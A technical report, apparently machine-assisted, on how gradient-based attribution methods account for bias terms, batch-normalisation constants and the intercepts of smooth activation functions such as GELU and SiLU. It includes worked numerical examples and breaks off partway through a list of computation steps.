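# Gradient-based attribution beyond ReLU networks: how bias and intercept terms are handled

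## Gradients, biases and exact accounting in ReLU networks

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model in terms of its input features. If an image classifier labels a photograph as a fireboat, for example, an attribution method gives each pixel a share of the score for that label. Gradient-based methods compute these shares from derivatives of the output, which neural-network training software already provides. Networks also add constants, called biases, to their intermediate results regardless of the input. An explanation in terms of input features alone must therefore either leave out the biases' contribution or assign it to the features.

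How hard it is to account exactly for a network's output depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each layer. In networks built on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the gradient and the stored constants together account for the whole output. With smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU, they leave a remainder. The ReLU case comes first because every later method either extends this exact accounting or tries to restore it.

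### Layers, scores and gradients

A layer of a feedforward network multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The result, z = Wx + b, is the pre-activation. The layer then applies an activation function σ to each entry of z and passes σ(z) to the next layer. ReLU is the function max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit, or neuron, is one entry of the layer, and a ReLU unit is active when its pre-activation is positive.

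The last layer of a classifier normally has no activation function of this kind. It produces one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) includes this choice in its definition of the model f. One reason to explain the logit is that a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the final nonlinearity adds a constant of its own. Another is that the sigmoid flattens large scores. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a sigmoid applied to the sum of two inputs. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the paper's method assigns 0.5 of the output to the first. If both are 100, it assigns 0.25 to each, although each still adds 100 to the sigmoid's input.

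The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of the logit with respect to each feature. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the logit changes with feature i. Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule, working backwards from the output. At each ReLU, it multiplies by 1 if the unit was active and by 0 if it was not.

### Gradient × input on a linear model

People debug a linear model f(x) = w·x + b by looking at the products of its coefficients and feature values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network. This leads to gradient × input, which gives feature i the share xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For the linear model, the shares are wᵢxᵢ and add up to f(x) − b.

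Whether that is a full account depends on which total the shares must sum to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, give two versions of completeness, which require the shares to sum either to the output f(x) or to the difference f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a reference input called the baseline. A linear model has f(0) = b, so gradient × input already satisfies the difference version with a baseline of zero. For the shares to sum to the output, b needs its own entry. From here on, completeness means that all shares, including those of the biases where a method counts them, add up to the output.

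*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) combines completeness with two other axioms, sensitivity (roughly, a feature that changes the output gets a nonzero share) and linearity (the shares of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their shares). On a smooth enough model, any method that satisfies all three equals gradient × input plus a remainder. On a linear model the remainder is zero, so every such method gives gradient × input.

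However, the split between features and bias depends on where each feature has its zero. If a model computes 2C + 5 from a temperature C in degrees Celsius, its output at 20 degrees is 45, with 40 attributed to the temperature and 5 to the bias. In kelvins, the same model is 2K − 541.3, and the same output is split into 586.3 for the temperature and −541.3 for the bias. Both attributions are complete, because each sums to 45. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient × input uses an implicit reference of all zeros. In an image classifier that subtracts the mean colour before its first layer, "zero" is a mean-coloured pixel, and changing the preprocessing moves credit between pixels and biases even when every prediction stays the same.

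### ReLU networks without biases

A deep ReLU network is not linear, but without biases it keeps the one property that the accounting needs. For any positive number k, ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), and the same holds for multiplication by a weight matrix. Scale the input by k, and every pre-activation in the first layer grows by the factor k, then every activation, then every pre-activation in the second layer, and so on up to the logit. Hence

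f(kx) = k f(x) for every k > 0.

Mathematicians call such a function positively homogeneous of degree one. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, derive the accounting identity by taking k = 1 + ε with ε very small. By homogeneity the output rises by εf(x). By the definition of the gradient it rises by ε∇f(x)·x. The two must agree, so

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x.

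The shares of gradient × input therefore add up exactly to the logit. For example, take the small network f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The pre-activations are 4 and 1, so both units are active and the output is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient is (1, 4), which gives shares of 3 and 4.

The argument is a special case of Euler's rule for homogeneous functions. If f(tx) = tᵏf(x) for every t > 0, then f has degree k. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives

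x·∇f(x) = k f(x).

Gradient × input adds up to the output only for functions that are homogeneous of degree one. A function of degree zero does not change when the whole input is scaled by a positive factor, so its attributions sum to zero. The product x₁x₂ has degree two. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so each feature gets the full x₁x₂ and the total is twice the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) treats language models whose layers multiply two functions of the same input. Once the method has made both functions linear, plain gradient × input doubles a path's attribution each time the path crosses such a layer.

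Homogeneity also removes some of the disagreement between methods. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the change in each feature. In a network that is homogeneous of degree one, the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x for every positive α, so with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients reduces to gradient × input and needs only one backward pass. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used this property by training the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 without bias terms. This solves the accounting problem by changing the network, so it doesn't help explain a network that already exists.

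### Biases as inputs fixed at 1

With biases the scaling argument fails, since doubling the input does not double Wx + b. The standard repair is to write each bias bⱼ as bⱼuⱼ, where uⱼ is an additional input that always has the value 1. The network is now a function of x and u together, and it has no constants left. Scaling x and u by the same factor scales every pre-activation by that factor, so Euler's rule with k = 1 applies to the enlarged input:

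f = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼ · ∂f/∂uⱼ.

Because bⱼ and uⱼ enter the network only through their product, the derivative with respect to uⱼ at uⱼ = 1 is bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ. Substituting this gives the full-gradient decomposition,

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b.

The attribution to each bias is its value times the derivative of the logit with respect to it. This takes almost no extra computation. Each bias is added to a pre-activation with coefficient 1, so its derivative equals the derivative with respect to that pre-activation, which backpropagation already computes.

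Adding three biases to the small network above gives f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) + 0.5. At the same input, both pre-activations are 3 and the output is 6 − 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The gradient has not changed, so gradient × input still gives the features 3 and 4. The biases get −2, −2 and 0.5, and the five shares add up to 3.5. The feature shares alone add up to 7, which matches neither of the usual targets. It is twice the output, and the difference from a baseline of zero is 5, because f(0, 0) is −1.5. In the linear model, the feature shares did add up to that difference.

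The identity also has a geometric reading, because a ReLU network is locally affine. Around almost any input there is a neighbourhood in which no unit switches on or off, and there the network equals a fixed linear map plus a constant. Wang and colleagues write out both parts. The linear map is the product of all the weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero, and the constant is the sum of all the biases, each carried forward through the same reduced matrices. This constant is the total share of the biases. It can change from one neighbourhood to another because the input determines which units are active, and therefore which biases reach the output. The biases can thus carry considerable information about the input. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network that used only this bias part still correctly classified more than 30% of the test images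 in CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes.

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, restates the decomposition and makes its conditions explicit. No ReLU may have an input of exactly zero, and no two entries may tie for the largest value in a max-pooling window, which is the value the layer passes on. Under these conditions, the total bias share depends only on the function the network computes near the input x, so two networks that agree on a neighbourhood of x have the same total even if their weights or architectures differ.

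The shares of individual biases have no such guarantee. Armenta uses the function g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1, which equals x everywhere, for a different purpose, but it also illustrates this point. At x = 3, the input gets 3, the bias −1 in the first unit gets −1 and the output bias gets 1. The same function written as f(x) = x has no biases. The two bias shares in g therefore have to cancel, but their individual values depend on how the network is written. At x = 1, where the ReLUs have their kink, even the total bias share depends on how the network is written. With the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at zero, g assigns the whole output of 1 to the bias, while f assigns it to the input.

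### The constants of batch normalisation

Many image networks contain a second source of constants. Batch normalisation rescales the values in each channel so that they have a standard mean and spread during training. At test time it uses stored estimates of the mean μ and variance s², together with two learned parameters γ and β, and maps a value v to γ(v − μ)/√(s² + ε) + β, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Multiplied out, this is v times a fixed factor plus the constant

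β − γμ/√(s² + ε).

The layer is thus an ordinary affine map, and its whole constant belongs in b with the other biases. Armenta explicitly warns against counting only β, an easy mistake because the software labels that parameter as a bias. With γ = 1, β = 0.1, μ = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the constant is −3.9, to which β contributes only 0.1.

Srinivas and Fleuret include these constants but call them implicit biases, whereas this report calls them explicit because the network stores them. They observe that in practical networks these constants are often much larger than the ordinary bias parameters and might matter more, but they give no measurements. If this is right, an implementation that collects only the declared bias parameters could miss most of the bias share. Comparing its total with the logit would reveal the error.

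A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, pointed out that a batch-normalisation layer can be merged into the neighbouring linear or convolutional layer, and asked whether the explanation stays the same. The total stays the same, because merging replaces the convolution's bias and the normalisation constant with a single constant whose share is the sum of their two shares. However, a picture that shows each constant separately can change. It can change more if it ignores the signs of the shares before adding them, because a large positive share and a large negative one then no longer cancel.

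### Saturation and sudden jumps

An exact sum does not settle whether the shares are sensible. The best-known test case comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who used it against plain gradients:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives x, the only feature, an attribution of 0, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a violation of sensitivity. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x an attribution of 1.

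Srinivas and Fleuret work through the same example with both biases included, the 1 outside the ReLU and the 1 inside it. At x = 2 the pre-activation is −1 and the unit is inactive, so the inner bias has derivative 0 and gets 0. The outer bias has derivative 1 and gets 1. The input gets 0, so the shares sum to the output, 1. They argue for this account because it needs no baseline, whereas the result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline chosen. With a baseline of 1.5, for instance, integrated gradients also gives x 0, because the function is flat between 1.5 and 2.

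Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they are asking different questions. If the question is what the output consists of at this point, given the slope there, a constant is an acceptable answer. It is not an acceptable answer to what the feature did compared with its absence, which also requires a baseline to define absence. The full-gradient decomposition addresses only the first question, so the zero in the example is not evidence that x did not matter.

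Discontinuity is a more awkward problem. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated it in 2017 with a single ReLU whose bias is −10. Just below x = 10, the unit is inactive and every share is 0. Just above, at 10 + ε, the output is only ε, but gradient × input assigns 10 + ε to x and −10 to the bias. The shares add up to the output on both sides of the threshold, but each jumps by about 10 while the output barely changes. Their method, DeepLIFT, distributes the change in output relative to a reference input. It assigns ε to x and never assigns anything to a bias. The shares in the saturation example also jump. Slightly below x = 1, the input gets almost 1, the outer bias 1 and the inner bias −1. Slightly above it, the input and the inner bias both get 0. Another NeurIPS reviewer cited these jumps as a reason to doubt whether an explanation should follow the local linear map so closely. The objection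 matters when an input lies near many thresholds at once, which is hard to rule out in a network with millions of units.

### Earlier work on biases as inputs

Researchers had counted biases as inputs before 2019. Much of the earlier discussion concerned layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the output backward one layer at a time, dividing each unit's amount, or relevance, among the terms of its pre-activation in proportion to their size. If a unit passes on exactly its activation, and its activation equals its pre-activation, the division cancels and each term wᵢxᵢ gets wᵢxᵢ, which is its gradient × input. In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues used this cancellation to show that LRP reduces to gradient × input when the bias is one of the terms in the sum. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved the same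 for networks with ReLU and max-pooling, representing each bias by a constant input neuron whose activation is 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also noted that the bias terms can take part of the relevance under LRP's definition. The DeepLIFT example with −10 for the bias is also from 2017.

The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to the jumps listed the two 2016 papers and the DeepLIFT example, and asked Srinivas and Fleuret to cite such work, but credited them with the extension to activation functions other than ReLU. In the published paper, Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that others had seen how biases make gradient attributions complete, and present using that fact to build an attribution method as their own contribution.

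### Activation functions that break the identity

The extension was necessary because one step of the proof requires σ(kz) = kσ(z) for positive k. Equivalently, zσ′(z) = σ(z), which means that the tangent to the activation function at z passes through the origin. This condition forces σ(z)/z to be constant on each side of zero, so the graph must consist of two straight rays that meet at the origin. ReLU qualifies, as do the absolute value and leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative numbers. Armenta shows that functions of this form are the only continuous ones that satisfy the condition.

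A piecewise linear activation can still break exact accounting, although the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues states its result for piecewise linear functions. Hard-tanh, for example, equals z between −1 and 1 and stays constant at −1 or 1 outside that range. At z = 3 its value is 1 and its slope is 0, so neither the gradient nor any bias in the network accounts for the output. For smooth functions, the tangent line misses the origin almost everywhere. For tanh at z = 0.105, where the function is still nearly a straight line, Armenta gives a ratio σ(z)/z of 0.9963 and a slope of 0.9891. The gap is small there, but it widens as the curve flattens.

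GELU and SiLU, the usual activation functions in transformer language models, are smooth and have the same problem. Each unit adds a remainder σ(z) − zσ′(z) that depends on the input and is not a stored parameter, so gradient × input and the stored biases no longer sum to the logit.

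## The intercept of a smooth activation function

The remainder σ(z) − zσ′(z) is the height at which the tangent to the activation function at z crosses the vertical axis. For ReLU this height is zero, so the gradient and the stored biases are enough in a ReLU network. For smooth functions it depends on the pre-activation z.

### The tangent at one point

Let z be a unit's pre-activation at the current input, and let t be any other value it might take. The tangent at z is the line through the point (z, σ(z)) with slope σ′(z):

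T(t) = σ(z) + σ′(z)(t − z).

Collecting the terms that do not contain t gives

T(t) = σ′(z)·t + b_σ(z), with b_σ(z) = σ(z) − zσ′(z).

The line equals b_σ(z) at t = 0, so b_σ(z) is its intercept. At t = z the line equals σ(z), so the slope and intercept together reproduce the unit's output exactly, whatever the shape of the curve.

At a positive z, ReLU has value z and slope 1, so the intercept is z − z = 0. At a negative z, its value and slope are both 0, so the intercept is also 0. Leaky ReLU has value az and slope a at a negative z, so its intercept there is az − az = 0. Neither function has a tangent at z = 0, because the slopes on the two sides differ.

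### Intercepts of the common functions

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines GELU as zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. By the product rule, its slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the normal density. The intercept is the function's value minus z times the slope, which simplifies to −z²φ(z). At z = 2, the value is 1.954 and the slope is 1.085, so the intercept is 1.954 − 2.170 = −0.216.

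In *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed SiLU for game-playing networks. SiLU replaces Φ(z) with the sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), written as s here and in the table. The sigmoid has slope s(1 − s), so the same steps give an intercept of −z²s(1 − s). Softplus, another smooth relative of ReLU, is ln(1 + eᶻ) and has slope s.

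| Activation | Slope σ′(z) | Intercept b_σ(z) | At z = −2 | At z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU (z ≠ 0) | constant on each side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | s(1 − s) | s − zs(1 − s) | 0.329 | 0.671 |
| Tanh | 1 − tanh²z | tanh z − z(1 − tanh²z) | −0.823 | 0.823 |
| Softplus | s | ln(1 + eᶻ) − zs | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| SiLU | s + zs(1 − s) | −z²s(1 − s) | −0.420 | −0.420 |
| GELU | Φ(z) + zφ(z) | −z²φ(z) | −0.216 | −0.216 |

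GELU and SiLU have the same pattern because both multiply the pre-activation by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that never decreases as z grows. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, write ReLU, GELU and SiLU in this common form, σ(z) = z·g(z). The slope is then g(z) + zg′(z), and the intercept is

b_σ(z) = −z²g′(z).

The intercept is never positive, because g never decreases and g′ is therefore never negative. ReLU's gate is a step from 0 to 1, so its g′ is 0 everywhere except at the kink. As Hendrycks and Gimpel put it, GELU weights its inputs by their magnitude, whereas ReLU gates them by their sign. The slope of a GELU unit therefore includes an extra term, zg′(z), for the change in the gate. Multiplying the slope by z gives the output plus z²g′(z), and the intercept subtracts that excess.

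At z = 0 the factor z² removes the intercept. Far from 0 the gate is almost flat, and g′ shrinks faster than z² grows. In between, the intercept reaches its largest size where its derivative vanishes:

b_σ′(z) = σ′(z) − σ′(z) − zσ″(z) = −zσ″(z).

Away from z = 0, this happens where σ″ is zero, which for these two functions is where the slope is at its maximum or minimum. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025), a paper on graph neural networks, derives GELU's second derivative as φ(z)(2 − z²), which is zero at z = ±√2 ≈ ±1.41. The intercept is −0.294 at both points. For SiLU, Elfwing and colleagues place the maximum and minimum slope near z = ±2.4, where the intercept is −0.439.

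SiLU's intercept also fades more slowly than GELU's. At z = 4 it is still −0.283, while GELU's is −0.002. Even GELU's intercept can be much larger than the difference between GELU and ReLU. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) proves that GELU(z) differs from z by at most φ(z) when z is positive. At z = 3 that bound is 0.0044, but the intercept is −0.040, because the slope there is still about 1.2% above 1 and the intercept formula multiplies this excess by z.

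For negative pre-activations, the intercept can be larger in magnitude than the output. At z = −2, GELU outputs −0.046. Its slope is −0.085, so slope times pre-activation is +0.170 and the intercept is −0.216. A ReLU unit would contribute nothing at this point. SiLU has its minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28, where the slope is zero, so the intercept makes up the whole output.

Sigmoid and tanh behave differently because they flatten out at a value other than zero. As the tangent becomes horizontal, its intercept approaches the output. For sigmoid the intercept rises from 0 at very negative z to 1 at very positive z, and for tanh it rises from −1 to 1. At z = 2 the intercept makes up 85% of tanh's output and 76% of sigmoid's. The saturation problem from the earlier ReLU example appears gradually here, because a flatter curve leaves less of the output for gradient × input to distribute.

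The intercept of softplus is positive everywhere. It peaks at ln 2, or about 0.693, when z = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. It therefore differs in sign from the intercept of GELU, even though both functions are smooth versions of ReLU.

The intercept also measures how far a function departs from the scaling property that makes ReLU's accounting exact, σ(λz) = λσ(z) for λ > 0. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) measures this departure for GELU as the root-mean-square difference between GELU(λz) and λGELU(z), with pre-activations z drawn from a standard normal distribution. For large λ, the root-mean-square difference grows by about 0.127 per unit of λ. For λ close to 1, GELU(λz) − λGELU(z) is approximately −(λ − 1)b_σ(z), so the intercept describes the departure for very small changes of scale.

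Under that distribution, the average GELU output is 0.282 and the average intercept is −0.141, half the size. These averages give only a rough sense of scale, because pre-activations in trained networks may not be normally distributed. They still suggest that the intercept of a single unit is too large to ignore.

### Exact at the point, approximate around it

Two claims about the tangent are easy to confuse. One is that it reproduces σ(z) at the current pre-activation, which is exact and holds by construction. The other is that it describes the activation function near z, which is an approximation. For a small step δ, the error is

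σ(z + δ) − T(z + δ) ≈ ½σ″(z)δ².

ReLU's second derivative σ″ is zero on either side of its kink, so the tangent stays exact until the step reaches the kink. GELU's tangent is not exact on any interval, so a network of such units is generally not locally affine.

The sign of the error depends on the curvature. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) divides GELU into three regions, a convex one between −√2 and √2 and a concave one on each side. A small step therefore ends above the tangent in the middle region and below it in the outer regions. For example, raising z from 2 to 2.1 gives an output of 2.0625, while the tangent gives 2.0630. The formula gives an error of −0.00054, which agrees with the actual difference.

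The size of the intercept does not indicate how accurate the linear approximation is nearby. GELU's curvature is greatest at z = 0, where σ″ is 0.798 and the intercept is zero. A step of 0.1 from there produces an error of 0.004, about seven times the size of the error from the same step at z = 2. At z = √2, where the intercept is largest in size, the curvature is zero and the same step produces an error of about −0.00007.

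For functions with σ(0) = 0, the intercept measures the tangent's error when the pre-activation moves from z back to 0. At z = 2, the GELU tangent predicts −0.216 for a pre-activation of 0, but the true value is 0. This matters when someone reads a share as the effect of removing a feature. Removal can move a pre-activation a long way, and the tangent may then predict the result poorly even if the shares sum exactly at the starting point.

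Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, say that a linear model wx + b can reasonably approximate a smooth network locally, and point out that attribution methods usually overlook b. With the right b, the linear model matches the network's output exactly at the current input. For nearby inputs, the match depends on the network's curvature and how far they are from the current input.

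### What the name "bias" assumes

Srinivas and Fleuret call the intercept an implicit bias and append it to the vector of stored biases. The name fits at a single input, because the input fixes every slope. The linearised network is then an affine map in which each intercept is an added constant, like a stored bias.

Their general definition provides weaker support. They count any part of the output that the input gradient doesn't account for as an implicit bias, so the terms add up to the output by definition. Checking the sum can therefore expose a programming error, but a correct sum is no evidence that the intercept behaves like a bias.

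Unlike a stored bias, which is the same for every input, the intercept changes with z at the rate −zσ″(z). When z rises from 2 to 2.1, a GELU unit's output increases by 0.108, of which the slope term zσ′(z) accounts for 0.086 and the intercept for 0.022. About a fifth of the unit's response to this change therefore appears in a term labelled "bias".

For sigmoid and tanh, the intercept strictly increases with the pre-activation z, so it determines z exactly. GELU's intercept is the same at z and −z and approaches zero far from the origin, so it only narrows a nonzero z down to at most four values. A method that leaves out the bias share therefore loses information about the input.

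In a ReLU network, too, the share of a stored bias varies with the input, because it depends on which ReLUs are active. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this share is constant within each linear region of a piecewise linear network. With smooth activations, both the shares of the stored biases and the intercepts can change with every small change in the input.

An experimenter can set a stored bias to zero and run the network again to observe the effect, but the intercept has no parameter to set to zero, and removing it would mean replacing the activation function. The usual way to absorb biases into weights is to add an entry of 1 to each layer's input, as Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026) do in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*. Each bias then becomes an ordinary weight. This doesn't work for an intercept, because the weight would have to change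 from one input to the next.

### The choice of zero

The intercept is the height of a line at zero, so it depends on which point is chosen as zero. A GELU unit with one feature x = 1.5, weight 1 and stored bias 0.5 has a pre-activation of 2. Its output of 1.954 splits into 1.628 for the feature, 0.543 for the stored bias and −0.216 for the intercept.

The same unit can be written without a stored bias by making its activation function GELU(u + 0.5), with u = 1.5. The output and its slope are unchanged, but the intercept of the new function is 1.954 − 1.628 = 0.327. The intercept is now positive because it includes the former bias share. The combined contribution of bias and intercept is the same as before, so how it is divided between them depends on how the network is written.

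Sigmoid and tanh give another example, in which the zero of the output shifts. Because s(z) = ½ + ½tanh(z/2), any sigmoid unit can be rewritten as a tanh unit with rescaled weights and an added constant. At z = 2, the sigmoid's intercept is 0.671. In the tanh version, 0.5 of this is a stored bias and the remaining 0.171 is the intercept of the tanh term.

Moving the zero of an input feature changes the combined bias share as well, as in the earlier temperature example. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on pixel values between 0 and 1. They then built a second network for the same images with values between −1 and 0. If m is the constant vector added to every image, replacing each first-layer bias b with b − w·m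 cancels the shift:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Every pre-activation and prediction stays the same, and both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. The raw gradients were identical too, but gradient × input produced different pictures. It always gives a pixel with the value 0 a share of 0, and that pixel is black in the first encoding and white in the second.

The full-gradient decomposition shows where the difference goes. The feature shares change by ∇f·m in total, and the shares of the first-layer biases change by −∇f·m, so the sum still equals the output. The MNIST network had no intercepts, since all its units were ReLUs, but the same algebra applies to smooth activations. Shifting the feature in the GELU example by −1 gives x = 0.5 and a stored bias of 1.5:

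| Encoding | Feature | Stored bias | GELU intercept | Bias share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1.5, b = 0.5 | 1.628 | 0.543 | −0.216 | 0.327 | 1.954 |
| x = 0.5, b = 1.5 | 0.543 | 1.628 | −0.216 | 1.412 | 1.954 |

The GELU intercept stays the same because it depends only on the pre-activation. But the height of the unit's tangent at x = 0, which is the combined bias share, rises from 17% to 72% of the output, even though the unit computes the same thing for the same image.

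Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone can exploit this freedom. They chose a shift to make gradient × input resemble a hand-drawn cat, and limited it to between −0.3 and 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the digit's explanation under gradient × input, and under integrated gradients with either a zero-vector or a black-image baseline, although the uniform shift had not affected the results with the black baseline. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from how the data vary, was the only attribution method in this test that did not show the cat.

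They conclude from these results that a reliable method should give the same explanation before and after such a shift. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. A linear model with D features has D slopes and one constant, and a saliency map with D numbers cannot represent all of them. Reporting the constant separately solves that problem, but the constant's size still depends on which input is chosen as zero.

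## Adding up the intercepts across a whole network

Each unit's intercept affects the logit only through the layers above it, so it must be scaled by its effect on the logit before it is added to the other contributions. The scale factors are gradients that backpropagation already computes, and with them the contributions sum exactly to the logit.

### The derivation, layer by layer

Number the linear layers from 1 to n and write h₀ for the input x. Layer l computes the pre-activations zₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ. Every layer except the last then applies the activation function, hₗ = σ(zₗ), and the last pre-activation zₙ is the logit f. Backpropagation produces two gradients per layer:

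- pₗ = ∂f/∂zₗ, the gradient at the pre-activation
- qₗ = ∂f/∂hₗ, the gradient at the activation function's output

Backpropagating through the activation function multiplies each unit's gradient by the function's slope, so pₗ = σ′(zₗ)qₗ. Backpropagating through the weights gives qₗ₋₁ = Wₗᵀpₗ.

The derivation follows one quantity, gradient × activation, which is the sum of a layer's values, each multiplied by the gradient at the same place. At the logit it equals f, because the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. At the input it is gradient × input. In a linear layer, inserting the formula for zₗ splits off the stored biases:

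pₗ·zₗ = pₗ·(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ) = qₗ₋₁·hₗ₋₁ + pₗ·bₗ.

At an activation function, each output equals slope times pre-activation plus intercept, which splits off the intercepts:

qₗ·hₗ = qₗ·(σ′(zₗ)zₗ + b_σ(zₗ)) = pₗ·zₗ + qₗ·b_σ(zₗ).

Starting from f = pₙ·zₙ, the two equations apply in turn. Each leaves one group of constants behind and passes the rest of the total one step closer to the input, where only gradient × input remains:

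f(x) = ∇f·x + Σₗ pₗ·bₗ + Σₗ qₗ·b_σ(zₗ).

The first sum runs over all n linear layers and the second over the n − 1 layers with an activation function. With ReLU, the second sum is zero, leaving the full-gradient decomposition for ReLU networks.

The two sums use different gradients because the constants enter at different points. A stored bias enters before the activation function, so the function's slope scales its effect on the logit. An intercept is already part of the function's output, so the slope doesn't apply to it.

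Together the two sums equal f(x) − ∇f·x, which is the value of the whole network's tangent plane at zero input. *Full-Jacobian Representation of Neural Networks* (Srinivas, 2019), an early version of the method, started from this plane and added an intercept term to the gradient to describe the plane completely.

The substitution can also stop at an intermediate layer. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) shows that a ReLU network's output can be decomposed completely at any layer into that layer's gradient × activation and the shares of all later biases. One backward pass gives all of these decompositions. For a photograph of a gazelle, the image classifier ResNet-50 had a logit of 18.3, but the summed gradient × activation was negative in many layers, so the biases after those layers contributed more than the entire logit. In a smooth network,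 a decomposition that stops early must also include the later intercepts.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that if two functions have complete decompositions, so do their composition and their sum. The result for sums covers skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The paper counts only stored biases, so SiLU fails its condition. At z = 1, for example, SiLU's slope times its pre-activation is 0.928, but its output is 0.731. The difference, −0.197, is the intercept, so SiLU meets the condition once its intercept counts as a bias. Average pooling is linear, and max-pooling passes on one value unchanged, so neither adds an intercept. Attention and layer normalisation multiply or divide activations by one another and need separate treatment.

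### An example with two inputs

For example, the network f(x₁, x₂) = 2·SiLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 0.5 has a pre-activation of 2 at the input (1, 1). At that pre-activation, SiLU has the value 1.762, the slope 1.091 and the intercept −0.420, so the network's output is 2 × 1.762 − 0.5 = 3.023. The gradient of f with respect to SiLU's output is 2, the weight that follows SiLU, and the gradient with respect to the pre-activation is 2 × 1.091 = 2.182.

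| Source | Value | Gradient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 4.363 | 4.363 |
| x₂ | 1 | −2.182 | −2.182 |
| Inner bias | 1 | 2.182 | 2.182 |
| SiLU intercept | −0.420 | 2 | −0.840 |
| Outer bias | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.023 |

With ReLU instead of SiLU, the output would be 3.5 and the shares would be 4, −2, 2, 0 and −0.5. SiLU's steeper slope at this point makes the first three shares about 9% larger in magnitude, but its negative intercept more than offsets the increase in their sum.

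Using the wrong gradient makes the total wrong. If the intercept takes the gradient at the pre-activation, its share becomes −0.916 and the total 2.947. If the inner bias takes the gradient at SiLU's output, its share becomes 2 and the total 2.842. These errors are small only because the slope is close to 1. Near z = −1.28, where SiLU's slope is zero, the first mistake would remove the unit's whole output from the total. In a ReLU network, the first mistake would not change the total, because the intercepts are all zero. The second would change it whenever a unit with a nonzero bias is inactive and its output affects the logit, because the bias would then receive a share.

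The bias share here is 2.182 − 0.840 − 0.5 = 0.842. This differs from the output at the zero input, f(0, 0) = 0.962, because the function is curved and its tangent plane at (1, 1) has a different value at the origin. For the same reason, the feature shares sum to 2.182, while the output changes by 2.061 from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

Later layers can greatly change how much a unit's intercept contributes to the output, as a chain of two units shows. At x = 2, the function SiLU(−SiLU(x)) outputs −0.258. The inner and outer units have similar intercepts, −0.420 and −0.388. The outer intercept contributes its full value to the output. The inner one is multiplied by a gradient of only 0.074, because the outer SiLU is nearly flat at that point, so its share is −0.031. The input's share is 0.161, opposite in sign to the output. The intercepts of single units are therefore not enough to predict how large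 their shares will be in a deep network.

### Computing the shares

The calculation needs one forward and one backward pass:

1. Run the network in evaluation mode on the input, and store z and σ(z) for every unit.
2. Backpropagate from the chosen logit, and keep the gradients at both the pre-activations and the outputs of the activation functions.
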